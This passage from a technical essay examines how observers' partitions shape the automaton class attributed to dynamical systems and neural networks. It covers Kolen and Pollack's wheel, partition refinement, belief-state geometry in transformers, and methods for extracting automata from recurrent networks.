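They justify the last step by saying that the three-cell language is a finite union of context-sensitive languages. This isn't enough, because harder languages can combine into an easier one. For example, neither the strings of a's whose length is prime nor those whose length isn't prime form a context-free language, but together they make up the easier language of all strings of a's.

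The conclusion is still correct. In a context-free language, every long enough string contains a block, or two blocks close together, that can be repeated any number of times without leaving the language. In a long rⁿcⁿlⁿ, these blocks can't include symbols from all three runs, so repeating them enough times makes the counts far from equal.

### One wheel at one speed

The result looks different for a single wheel. At 20.3 samples a turn, the two-cell partition gives only three different sentences and the three-cell partition gives only four. A finite automaton can recognise any finite set of strings by listing them, so both languages are regular. An uncut record repeats every 203 samples, and either partition gives a loop of 203 states.

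At most speeds the record never repeats exactly, because the number of samples per turn is irrational. Berstel and Vuillon's *Coding rotations on intervals* notes that such a rotation can produce only 2n different strings of length n, as it does when the circle is cut into halves. That makes 100 strings of length 50, whereas coin flips could produce about 10¹⁵.

Neither a finite automaton nor a pushdown automaton can produce exactly these strings, because either machine would also produce strings in which some block repeats any number of times. On the wheel, the dot would start each repetition shifted by the same small angle, and these shifts would eventually carry it across a boundary, so the block cannot keep repeating. This holds for three cells as well as two.

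For one wheel at a steady speed, going from two cells to three doesn't change the class. It does so only when the analyst pools speeds and lets the runs grow without limit. The runs must be unbounded because, as Wiles and colleagues point out, an automaton with 22 states can handle matched runs of up to ten.

The comparison with English is also weaker than it looks. Linguists pool speakers because they think each speaker has command of an unlimited range of sentences, so more speakers give a better sample of that ability. Each wheel has only three sentences, so the unlimited pattern exists only in the collection that the analyst assembled.

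Kolen and Pollack answer this by putting the whole population into one machine. They simulate a deterministic system with five variables. Two give the position of the dot. A third follows the logistic map and supplies chaotic noise, and the remaining two smooth that noise into slow changes of speed. Runs are short when the dot moves fast and long when it moves slowly. When Kolen and Pollack plot the lengths of the runs of r's against those of the l's, the points lie along a diagonal that extends into the hundreds. With three cells, the points lie along a similar line in three dimensions.

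This shows that one system can have the pattern, but not that the runs have no upper limit. They have one unless the speed can come arbitrarily close to zero. An automaton with 1,202 states could handle exactly matched runs of up to 600, by the same count that gave 22 states for runs of up to ten.

A critic of Kolen and Pollack might reasonably give that objection little weight, because it applies to every computer. Wiles and colleagues observe that a digital computer with finite memory is also, strictly speaking, a finite automaton, but that it is more useful to treat it as a more powerful machine with practical limits. If finite memory doesn't stop people from saying that a laptop parses nested brackets, having a longest run shouldn't disqualify the wheel.

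The way the record is cut into sentences is a bigger weakness. Kolen and Pollack acknowledge that it can affect the class. If each sentence also includes the next run of r's, two cells give strings close to rⁿlⁿrⁿ, which a machine with a single stack can't recognize for the same reason it can't recognize rⁿcⁿlⁿ. The contrast between two cells and three therefore depends on ending every sentence after exactly one turn. Kolen and Pollack rightly count this as more evidence that the class depends on the observer. But it also means that the extra cell doesn't raise the class by itself, because the class depends jointly on the cells, the sentence boundaries and the range of speeds.

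### Why the wheel has no stack

Kolen and Pollack say the wheel contains nothing like a stack, even if its two-cell record is context-free. The dot turns at a constant speed, so nearly the same number of samples fall in each half, and the runs match without anything counting them. They reject the reply that the dot's speed and angle together implement a stack, because a stack must let one add and remove symbols at will.

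That is a good argument, but it relies on what the wheel could do in circumstances that never arose, which is the kind of fact the counterfactual condition concerns. Its conclusion is also the same whichever partition the analyst uses. Kolen and Pollack have therefore identified something about the wheel's machinery that doesn't depend on the observer. Their example undermines the inference from a record's class to the machine that produced the record, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about the machine.

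Kolen and Pollack warn that observation can suggest "frivolous explanations of physical phenomena", and the claim that a bicycle wheel contains a stack would be one. An analyst who had only the string of r's and l's might well propose a stack, but would soon give up the idea if they could stop the wheel, move the dot and start it again. Interpretability researchers can make equivalent changes to a network, so the argument is a problem for them mainly when they work from recorded activity alone.

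An observer who is allowed to compute can get much more out of a process than Kolen and Pollack's sensors do. Leupold studies a model called "computing by observing", in which an observer records a process and the record counts as the result of the computation. Different observers can interpret one particular process as computing any recursively enumerable function, roughly anything a computer program could compute. But the observer has to do a little computing too, much as the person reading Chalmers's tape had to count the 1s. Kolen and Pollack's sensors only report where the dot is, so their example is more modest and harder to dismiss.

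### Nearby states that drift apart

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen applied these worries to recurrent networks, where researchers were treating clusters of nearby states as the states of an automaton. He added the problem that, in some networks, states that start close together move apart, unlike the dots on the wheel.

Kolen's example network has three state units and takes no input. It outputs A when the first unit's activation is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the points were still together, but the ball had stretched in one direction. At the seventh step, they lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A and others gave B. By 50 steps, they had spread over the whole *attractor*, the region the network's activity settles into.

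Those 1,000 points lead to different outputs within seven steps, so they can't all be one state of an automaton. But an analyst would surely have put them in one cell. To that analyst, the network seems to choose at random between A and B, although its rule is deterministic.

Smaller cells only delay the split, because the distances grow exponentially at first. In the logistic map, for example, each step doubles a small difference in angle, so making the cells a thousand times smaller delays the split by about ten steps. Kolen concludes that an extracted state will eventually split, however finely the analyst divides the state space. He adds that telling a system with a few states and some randomness from a deterministic system with a great many states is very difficult and probably intractable.

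A machine that includes chance can still be a good description. The one-state coin-flipper exactly described the logistic map's symbols under the generating partition at 0.5. Kolen's example rules out only a small deterministic automaton for this network.

Wiles and colleagues say that recurrent networks can reliably act as finite automata, with each state corresponding to a region of the network's state space. They also describe networks that learn languages like rⁿlⁿ while their activations move towards an attractor or away from a repeller, a point that drives nearby activity away. They liken the path to winding up a spring in one dimension and unwinding it in another. No finite partition fully captures such a network, and extraction gives a series of increasingly detailed nondeterministic machines. In practice, noise blurs the tiny differences between states that the network relies on,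 so the network makes more mistakes as the strings get longer.

Kolen's network is poor evidence for his broader claim that the "researcher's bias" is what "determines that a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite state automata." An analyst who wanted the network to be a small deterministic automaton would fail, because the analyst's preferences don't affect how fast nearby points separate. Anyone can confirm this by starting the network from nearby points and watching the outputs.

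A related experiment further supports the charge of bias. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) took an untrained network with two state units and random weights, and fed it strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small automaton. The network's states clustered according to the most recent symbols, because each symbol maps the whole state space into a smaller region.

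In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols also determine the automaton's state. An analyst can therefore label the clusters with the grammar's states and get a correct map from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers had found real clusters but mistakenly credited them to training.

Kolen accepts that extraction does no harm when the goal is the automaton itself. An engineer may train a network only to find a good automaton, extract it, and throw the network away. If the automaton does its job, it doesn't matter whether the network ever worked the same way. This reasoning doesn't apply to interpretability, because people go on using the network.

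## When a system's own dynamics single out a partition

Kolen's example network pulled nearby states apart, so no small cell in it could serve as a state of a deterministic automaton. This suggests that if a system breaks up the cells of some partitions and keeps the cells of others together, an analyst can tell these partitions apart by running the system.

### Mapping and stepping in either order

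A partition is *lumpable* when the current cell and the input determine the next cell, regardless of the exact state inside the current cell. The earlier equation, m(F(x, u)) = T(m(x), u), must therefore hold for every state x and every input u. We can test this by applying the system's rule, with the same input, to every state in a cell. If the results are all in one cell, that cell is the entry in the automaton's table for that starting cell and input. The partition has no such table if any starting cell and input give results in more than one cell. In a system that involves chance, the current cell and the input must determine the probabilities of the next cell instead.

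*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an account of discrete-time recurrent networks, uses almost the same condition to define when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. For each input symbol, the network must map every point in one state's region into the next state's region. The regions need not cover the whole state space.

Putnam's partition meets the condition only along the trajectory he used to draw it. When his construction is applied to the logistic map, the map sends the first A cell to a range more than twice as wide as the B cell that should contain it.

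Lumpability still allows some partitions that we might want to exclude. Chalmers's tape passes the test, since its parity map holds for every tape and every input. Every deterministic system also has two trivial lumpable partitions, one that puts all states in a single cell and one that gives each state its own cell. The analyst therefore needs a reason to use more than one cell, and the system's outputs can provide that reason.

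### Splitting cells only where the outputs require it

*Partition refinement* computes the coarsest lumpable partition that puts states with different outputs in different cells. It starts with one cell for each output. If an input sends states in the same cell to different cells, the procedure splits that cell by destination, and it repeats this until no cell needs splitting. Some sequence of inputs would lead any two states it separates to different outputs, so every lumpable partition that respects the outputs must separate them too.

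Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, applied this to small recurrent networks they had trained to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Each network had two state units, so its state was a point in a square. For the network trained to reject any string with three 0s in a row, the refinement went as follows.

1. The output threshold cuts the square into an accept cell and a reject cell.
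2. A 0 sends some accept states to the reject cell and keeps the rest in the accept cell, so the accept cell splits in two.
3. Some of the states that survive one 0 would not survive another, so their cell splits as well.

That leaves four cells. One holds rejected strings, and the other three hold strings that can take no more 0s, one more, or two more. Every input now sends each cell into a single cell, so the splitting stops. Blair and Pollack proved that a machine reached in this way matches the network exactly. Their machine was the same four-state automaton that Tomita had found for the task by exhaustive search in 1982. But they had to run the procedure on a 500-by-500 grid of points, so they call the result strong evidence rather than a proof.

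One training epoch earlier, the network already classified all its training strings correctly, and its weights were only 0.004 in total distance from their later values. Yet the same procedure produced machines with up to 2,564 states, and an analyst could not have obtained a four-state machine at that point.

The analyst's remaining choice is the starting partition, which the training task determined in this case. The choice would be harder for a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next token, because the analyst would have to decide how close two sets of probabilities must be to count as the same output.

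The coarsest partition, however, gives only the smallest machine with the network's behaviour, which an outside observer could in principle have worked out without looking inside the network. Choosing this partition rules out the contrived parity machine on the tape, but it also erases the difference between testing for primes and doing nothing, as with Chalmers's zero-printing devices. Refinement identifies the distinctions a network must preserve to behave as it does, but not the steps by which the network computes them.

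### Cuts that lose nothing

For a chaotic system, the splitting may never stop. The rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. If the analyst cuts the range at one half, 0.1 and 0.3 are both in the lower cell, but they go to 0.2 and 0.6, which are in different cells. Refinement therefore splits the halves into quarters, the quarters into eighths, and so on without end.

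The endless splitting also means that the record of halves eventually separates any two starting values, so the partition is generating. If the analyst writes 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper, the record is the starting value in binary, which for 0.3 begins 01001.

Cutting the range into thirds also gives a generating partition, but it produces a different machine. Call the cells A, B and C, from the bottom up. Doubling spreads A evenly over A and B, B over C and A, and C over B and C. If the starting values are evenly spread, each symbol has two equally likely successors, and the pair is different for each symbol, so the machine needs three states. With halves, both symbols are equally likely to come next whatever came before, so one state is enough.

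The *entropy rate* of a record is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol given all the earlier ones. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has 0. The record of halves has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step. In the record of thirds, the three symbols are equally common, so a symbol on its own carries about 1.58 bits. But the previous symbol rules out one of the three, so the entropy rate is also 1 bit per step.

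The two rates agree because all of a system's generating partitions have the same entropy rate, as Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai showed in the late 1950s. They also showed that no other finite partition has a higher rate. A partition that loses information can have a lower one. When the analyst cuts the logistic map at 0.75, for example, A comes up two-thirds of the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next symbol. B leaves none, since A must follow it, so the entropy rate averages out to two-thirds of a bit.

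| System and cut | States | Bits a step |
|---|---|---|
| 2x mod 1, halves | 1 | 1 |
| 2x mod 1, thirds | 3 | 1 |
| Logistic map, cut at 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic map, cut at 0.75 | 2 | 2/3 |

The number of states depends on both the system and the partition, but the entropy rate depends only on the system, provided the partition loses no information. Kolen and Pollack's wheel, turning at a steady speed, has an entropy rate of zero under every partition. However, we can infer very little about which algorithm a network runs from its entropy rate alone. For example, the doubling map and a fair coin both have an entropy rate of 1 bit per step.

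### Histories that predict the same future

In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed building the machine from the record itself. Its causal states group histories by the futures they predict, and it is the smallest machine that predicts the record as well as possible.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that shows why the grouping has to depend on more than the next symbol. The process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point. If the first two symbols are 01, the random bit must be next, and a 0 is certain to follow it. If they are 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is a 0 only one time in four. The two histories give the same odds for the next symbol, but they belong to different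 causal states because the odds for the symbol after it differ.

Crutchfield and Young's method fixes this grouping once the record exists, but the record still depends on the analyst's choice of symbols. The doubling map has one causal state when the analyst cuts it into halves and three when the analyst cuts it into thirds, and both counts are correct. The analyst has less choice of symbols with a language model than with a wheel, because the text is already split into tokens before any interpretability researcher looks at it.

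### Noise and cells with room in them

The mathematics so far allows a cell to be as small as a single point, but noise rules this out. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton that performs the same computation. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises the theorem, if the computation is robust, the states correspond to separate closed regions that each have an interior, so each state has some room for error. When the network maps every region well inside the next one, a small disturbance can't push it into the wrong state, and the following step absorbs the disturbance.

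This case is very different from Putnam's rock, because the gaps between cells have a physical function. But the theorem covers only networks that robustly run an automaton, and an analyst still has to show that a given network does.

Casey also argued that noisy recurrent networks are no more powerful than finite automata. Maass and Orponen found a mistake in the proof in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. Casey had assumed that a closed and bounded region has room for only finitely many separate pieces with interiors. But infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, starting with 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4 and 1/7 to 1/6. Casey acknowledged the error and repaired the argument in *Correction to Proof* (1998).

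Maass and Orponen proved a more general result. Under a mild continuity condition, arbitrarily small noise limits such a system to regular languages, even if its probability of answering correctly only has to exceed one half by some fixed margin. They also showed that for every regular language, some network can recognise it perfectly if the noise can't move the state beyond a small enough distance. Gaussian noise can move the state any distance, and Maass and Sontag showed that under it a network can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0. A large enough disturbance will eventually push the network out of whatever region stores the first symbol, so a state under this kind of noise can only be something that lasts long enough to be useful.

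Maass and Orponen's general theorem also implies that a noisy system with a bounded state space cannot keep a readable record of every possible input history. If it could, an analyst could count as "accepting" exactly the states that follow strings of the form rⁿlⁿ, and the system would recognise a language that is not regular, which the theorem rules out. Such a system therefore cannot evade Chalmers's size limit by storing its whole past in the unlimited digits of a real number.

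These results carry over only partly to the networks that researchers study today, which run on digital chips, usually with no deliberate noise. Most current language models are transformers, which can read stored activations for every earlier token in the context instead of compressing the past into one state. A transformer therefore has something very like Chalmers's input memory, so claims about its internal states need evidence from the activations themselves.

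### Geometry worked out before anyone looked

Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such evidence with text from *hidden Markov models*. A model of this kind moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each hidden state is, and Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities the *belief state*. With three hidden states, it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new token x moves the point by Bayes' rule:

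η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of probabilities. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of each move between hidden states together with the token x, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. For a three-state process called Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

All of that follows from the data source alone. Shai and colleagues then trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded the 64 activations in its final residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They used linear regression to look for a flat projection of those activations that would place each input at its belief state, and the projection reproduced the fractal. They drew no cells. Each input's target came from the theory in advance, so they had only the 195 numbers of the linear map left to fit.

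With enough activations, a linear map might produce almost any shape, so the controls are important. Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, and it placed the other 80% about as accurately. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put everything near the centre of the triangle. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested untrained networks as well, and the fit was poor. That check was needed because, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, much as Kolen found with clusters in 1994.

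Riechers and colleagues also tested a rival description. They trained networks on two processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate, although a vector of a few numbers is enough to track each of them. The mathematics comes from quantum theory and its generalisations, but the networks are ordinary. They then compared how well the activations preserved the similarities between pairs of belief states under each description. R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) was at least 0.99 for the exact geometry and between 0.36 and 0.56 for a finite approximation based on the last three tokens. An analyst who insisted on finitely many hidden states would therefore have had a worse description. The comparison was slightly uneven, because for one process the approximation has as many coordinates as the network's residual stream, while the exact geometry has only two.

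Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) largely did without the fitted map in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most without using belief states. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the final activations again showed the expected fractal. The activations halfway through the layer, after the attention step, showed a different fractal.

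Attention can only add up contributions from earlier tokens, whereas Bayes' rule updates one token at a time. Piotrowski and colleagues modified the rule to allow for this, and the modified rule gave the halfway fractal for a middle range of Mess3 settings. It also implied that a token's weight shrinks by a constant factor for each step back in the text. The factor is 1 − 3x, where x is now the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states, so it is 0.55 when x = 0.15.

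When x is above one third, the factor is negative, but attention weights can't be. One attention head should then fail where two succeed, and this is what happened. A map that an analyst had fitted after the fact would have given no reason to expect this result. I think the halfway fractal and the shrinking weights are weaker evidence because they helped prompt the theory.

### What a linear fit leaves open

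A good linear fit shows that belief states can be read from the activations, but the network may represent some other quantity that determines them. In Mess3, belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly interchangeable, so a linear fit can't show which one the network represents. Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for next-token probabilities. The match appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers.

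Good prediction doesn't require a linear arrangement of belief states, either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this same process perfectly, but whose belief states are not linearly readable. Training must therefore be part of the reason trained networks arrange them linearly.

A fit can also succeed without showing how the network organizes the information. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes in a way hidden from the network. Linear regression recovered the geometry of all five, but it could have done so whether the network tracked them jointly or separately. Joint tracking takes 242 dimensions and separate tracking takes 10. Eleven dimensions covered 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation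 would have needed 135. The researchers had calculated the figures for both cases from the data source, so they could use the measured count to distinguish joint from separate tracking, which the regression could not do.

All these networks had trained on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them new. At the best layer, linear fits to the belief states reached R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Those scores overstate the evidence, because for three of the four families of models, fits also did surprisingly well on strings in which each letter was independent of the rest or depended only on the one before. A regression can probably get much of what it needs from activations that merely retain recent letters. The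 better evidence is that the fits beat these controls by more where the theory predicted a larger gap.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to match a different belief state, and the models' predictions moved towards those implied by that state. Random belief states had no such effect. Since next-token probabilities are part of a belief state, those probabilities alone might account for the whole shift. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

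The fit is weaker in ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write while nudging it at every token in one of eight directions. The active direction wandered around a ring, moving only between neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text gave an R² of 0.49 for the belief state over the eight directions. But a control transformer, trained on text in which the active direction jumped freely among the same eight, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit evidently didn't depend on having learned the ring.

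Jerpelea got a clearer answer by averaging the activations for each direction and testing which of the 2,520 possible circular orders best fitted the eight averages. The true order ranked first for the transformer trained on the ring and somewhere in the middle for the controls. I find this more convincing than a high R² because every other order had the same freedom to fit the averages.

In each of these experiments, the process that generated the data was known. Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary language, so researchers have to look for the geometry without knowing in advance what it should be. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of learned features that together form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can also arise without any mixture of hidden states, when the features cover different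 ranges of one varying quantity. Only one group had support from both prediction and intervention.

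## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues could calculate where each input should lie before they looked inside a network. In the older research on recurrent networks, which began around 1990, researchers had no such prediction to test. They knew which language they had trained a network on, but had to find its states by dividing up its activity. Most of them used seven languages that Tomita published in 1982. Each is a set of strings made from two symbols, such as the strings made only of a's, or those with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The smallest automaton for each language has between two and five states.

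### Grids and clusters

C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues cut the range of each unit into equal intervals, dividing the state space into a grid of boxes. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in each symbol, noted which box the network moved to, and repeated this from each new box until they found no more. Each box became a state of the automaton, and they then merged states that behave alike using a standard procedure. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that the original demonstration used networks with eight units. With two intervals per unit, the grid has 256 boxes for eight units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

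Other researchers recorded the network's states and sorted them with k-means, which groups points around k centres. The analyst sets the number of intervals or clusters, chooses the strings, and often tries several settings and keeps the automaton that scores best. The network determines which cells its state enters and which cell it moves to next from each.

Neither method checks whether the partition is lumpable. The grid method follows a single point from each box. Clustering methods commonly keep only the most frequent transition, so if 60% of the states in a cluster move to one cluster and 40% to another, the automaton records only the first. The result is a deterministic automaton whether or not the network behaves like one.

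Blair and Pollack varied the grid to test whether a network behaves as a finite automaton. If it does, the number of extracted states should stop growing once the grid is fine enough. They trained one small network on each Tomita language until it had learned its training strings, then applied partition refinement at two resolutions.

| Language | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
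| States, 200 × 200 grid | 2 | 341 | 272 | 2,052 | 21 | 7,123 | 264 |
| States, 500 × 500 grid | 2 | 881 | 808 | 7,248 | 7 | 39,200 | 806 |
| States in Tomita's automaton | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

For five of the seven networks, the number of states grew steeply as the grid became finer, so these networks were probably not running any finite automaton. With more training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 settled at four and three states on both grids, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 had not settled after 10,000 epochs. For those three, a much coarser grid might well have given small automata that classified the training strings correctly, which was all Giles and colleagues required of theirs.

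The network for language 5 has scattered states with no visible clusters, yet refinement extracted a seven-state automaton from it. A network can therefore run an automaton without the clusters that many researchers looked for.

### Clusters in networks that have learned nothing

A network can also have the clusters without having learned the automaton. Kolen showed this in 1994 with a randomly weighted network and the Reber grammar. In 1988, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already published a cluster diagram of an untrained network whose states were grouped by the latest symbol, but they later credited the clusters to training.

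The clusters form because each symbol shrinks the state space into its own region. Within that region is a smaller region for each possible preceding symbol, and so on. Because these regions exist before training, one can always build an output layer that gives each one the correct label. Kolen concluded that training seemed to adjust how the outputs were read from the states, rather than create the states. An analyst who attaches the grammar's labels to such regions does something close to what Putnam did with the rock, except that these regions continue to work for new strings.

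In the early 2000s, Barbara Hammer and Peter Tiňo proved that a recurrent network with small enough weights behaves, to any desired accuracy, like a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols. Networks usually start training with small weights, so they have this kind of memory before they learn anything. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková then extracted prediction machines from untrained networks and found that they corresponded to a known family of Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few. They argued that researchers should always compare a trained network with this baseline to see how much the network has learned.

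This baseline removes the evidence of learning for the Reber grammar, whose states depend only on the last two symbols. It weakens results on the Tomita languages much less, since no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to decide whether a string belongs to any of the seven. If a language allows only a's, a single b at the start rules a string out however many a's follow. In an untrained network with small weights, the states for that string and for a string of only a's would get closer with every further a. So if an automaton extracted from a trained network still separates the two strings after fifty symbols, training must have created the distinction. On strings of eight symbols, the longest that Kolen used, the effect of the initial b might still be detectable without any training.

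### Moving the boundaries where predictions fail

Henrik Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx, published in 2006, doesn't require the analyst to set the number of cells. It starts with a single cell and applies partition refinement to a sample of recorded states, merges cells that are indistinguishable on the recorded inputs, and stops when every recorded transition is deterministic. The analyst still chooses the sample and decides how to turn the network's outputs into symbols.

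Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied a version of it to a network that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network had 1,000 recurrent units, and they used a sample of 200 sentences. An early machine with seven states was easy to read and showed the network's strategy, which was almost always to predict "that" after a noun. Later machines were more accurate but very hard to read, and the procedure took 38 rounds to finish. One transition in the seven-state machine existed only because of how the last sentence in the sample ended.

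The recurrent weights in this network were random and fixed, and the researchers trained only the layers after them. The extracted states are therefore regions of an untrained system, and the trained layers determine which regions matter. Refinement found distinctions that the whole network relies on but, consistent with Kolen's point, could not show that training had created the states.

Weiss and colleagues relied on the network's answers instead. They used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the target accepts a given string, and running the network on that string gives the answer. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, what is a string that it classifies wrongly. No practical method can answer the second question for a neural network, so they searched for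 an error as follows.

1. They treat all hidden states as one cell and read off a crude machine from that partition.
2. They look for a string on which the crude machine and the proposed automaton disagree, and run the network on it.
3. If the automaton was wrong, L\* uses the string to correct it. If the crude machine was wrong, they split one cell in two and search again.

The final automaton then has separate states only where the network itself classified strings differently. The analyst mainly decides when to stop the search, which for some networks could otherwise run for a long time and produce more than 30,000 states.

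Using L\* removes most of the analyst's freedom, but it also changes what the automaton describes. L\* builds the automaton's states from the network's accept and reject decisions, so they are Myhill-Nerode classes of histories. The network's hidden states only help to find counterexamples. The automaton is therefore good evidence about which histories the network treats alike, but much weaker evidence about how it does so.

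The method also showed that some networks with 100% accuracy on both their training and test strings had not learned the intended language, and it found strings that they misclassified. An analyst who was only reading the intended language into the network would not have found these strings.

### Setting a tolerance

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, return to the hidden states. They first build a tree with a separate state for each prefix of the strings in a sample. They then merge two states if the network accepts both or rejects both, and if the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above 1 − κ. The analyst sets the tolerance κ, which together with the network determines the number of states.

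They trained networks with 100 units on strings of 100 symbols, built the trees from 300 strings of 10 symbols, and tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. With κ at 0.01, they recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, accuracy averaged 99.6%, and three runs in five gave exactly the right automaton. A k-means baseline with 20 clusters also recovered the first six, but it scored only 57% on the seventh.

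They also varied the tolerance κ for the second language, "ab" repeated any number of times. At κ = 0.5, the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.4, it was correct and nearly as small as possible. At 0.01, it was correct but had many redundant states, and minimization reduced it to two states.

A loose tolerance merges histories that the network treats differently, but running the network on more strings exposes the mistake. A strict tolerance leaves duplicate states, which minimization can remove without changing any output. If the tolerance is so strict that nothing merges, the tree never becomes a machine that can handle longer strings. An analyst can therefore get almost any number of states by changing κ, but has much less freedom to change the language the machine accepts.

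Some networks may also have a natural tolerance, because each unit's activation lies between −1 and 1 and training can push activations towards those limits. If all 100 units in a network were exactly at a limit, any two different states would differ in at least one unit, so their cosine would be at most 0.98. Any κ below 0.02 would then give the same states. Real networks only approach this condition, but an analyst can measure whether there is a gap between "same" and "different".

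*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends the method to networks that take numbers as inputs, so the analyst has to partition the inputs as well. This partition can also be visibly too coarse, when the network gives different outputs to two input sequences that are identical under it. Slimi and colleagues report automata of the right size and 100% fidelity for all seven Tomita languages. However, one three-state automaton had perfect fidelity even though the network it was extracted from misclassified about one string in a thousand. The strings they used to measure fidelity probably missed the network's mistakes.

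### Networks that make mistakes

When a network has learned a language perfectly, its automaton is the same as the language's, so a high score doesn't show whether an extraction method describes the network or merely finds the language. Imperfect networks are a better test because their automata differ from the language's.

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 networks and extracted automata from all of them by clustering and by L\*. They stopped training some of the Tomita networks early, so that none of these was more than 90% accurate. For languages 5 and 6, L\* gave automata with over 100 states, while clustering gave nearly the correct number. They count this in favour of clustering.

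That is reasonable for an engineer who wants the language, but it looks more like a fault in a description of the network. If an automaton gets every string right and the network gets at least one in ten wrong, the automaton misdescribes the network on every string that the network gets wrong. Clustering can produce such an automaton because the majority votes discard the exceptions. Dave and colleagues also made five automata for each network and kept the one that performed best on validation strings. The hundred-odd states from L\*, by contrast, are probably distinctions that the half-trained networks really made. Someone could still defend the smaller automaton as the rule that the network is starting to learn, but that is a prediction about further training.

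L\* had failures too, especially on LSTMs and GRUs, the two standard kinds of gated network, whose gates control what they keep and what they overwrite. Dave and colleagues also used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets and are not regular, so a finite automaton can only approximate them. The GRUs learned this task better than any other network, but many automata that L\* extracted from the GRUs and LSTMs did no better than guessing, so those automata don't describe the networks either.

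The network's architecture strongly affects all of these methods. In *second-order* networks, each input symbol in effect selects its own set of weights, much as it selects a column in an automaton's transition table. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found extraction most stable for these networks, while results for the other four kinds varied widely between Tomita languages. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports that extraction from second-order networks also stays fairly stable when the analyst changes conditions such as the number of clusters. An analyst who tested a method only on second-order networks would overestimate how often extraction works.

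Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, avoid gated networks for this reason. They use clustering and splitting to extract machines that rewrite words, for example by adding endings, from simple recurrent networks. During training they add a penalty that pushes the network towards finite-state behaviour, and during extraction they delete rare transitions that conflict with common ones. For Cebuano, their machine was as accurate as one written by experts, at 86.5%, but it had 280 states where the experts' had 30. This shows that one can train a network to be easy to discretize, but it is little evidence that ordinary networks are.

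### States that merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the states of a network as it learned. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, using every sequence of up to ten symbols. The trained network also worked on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

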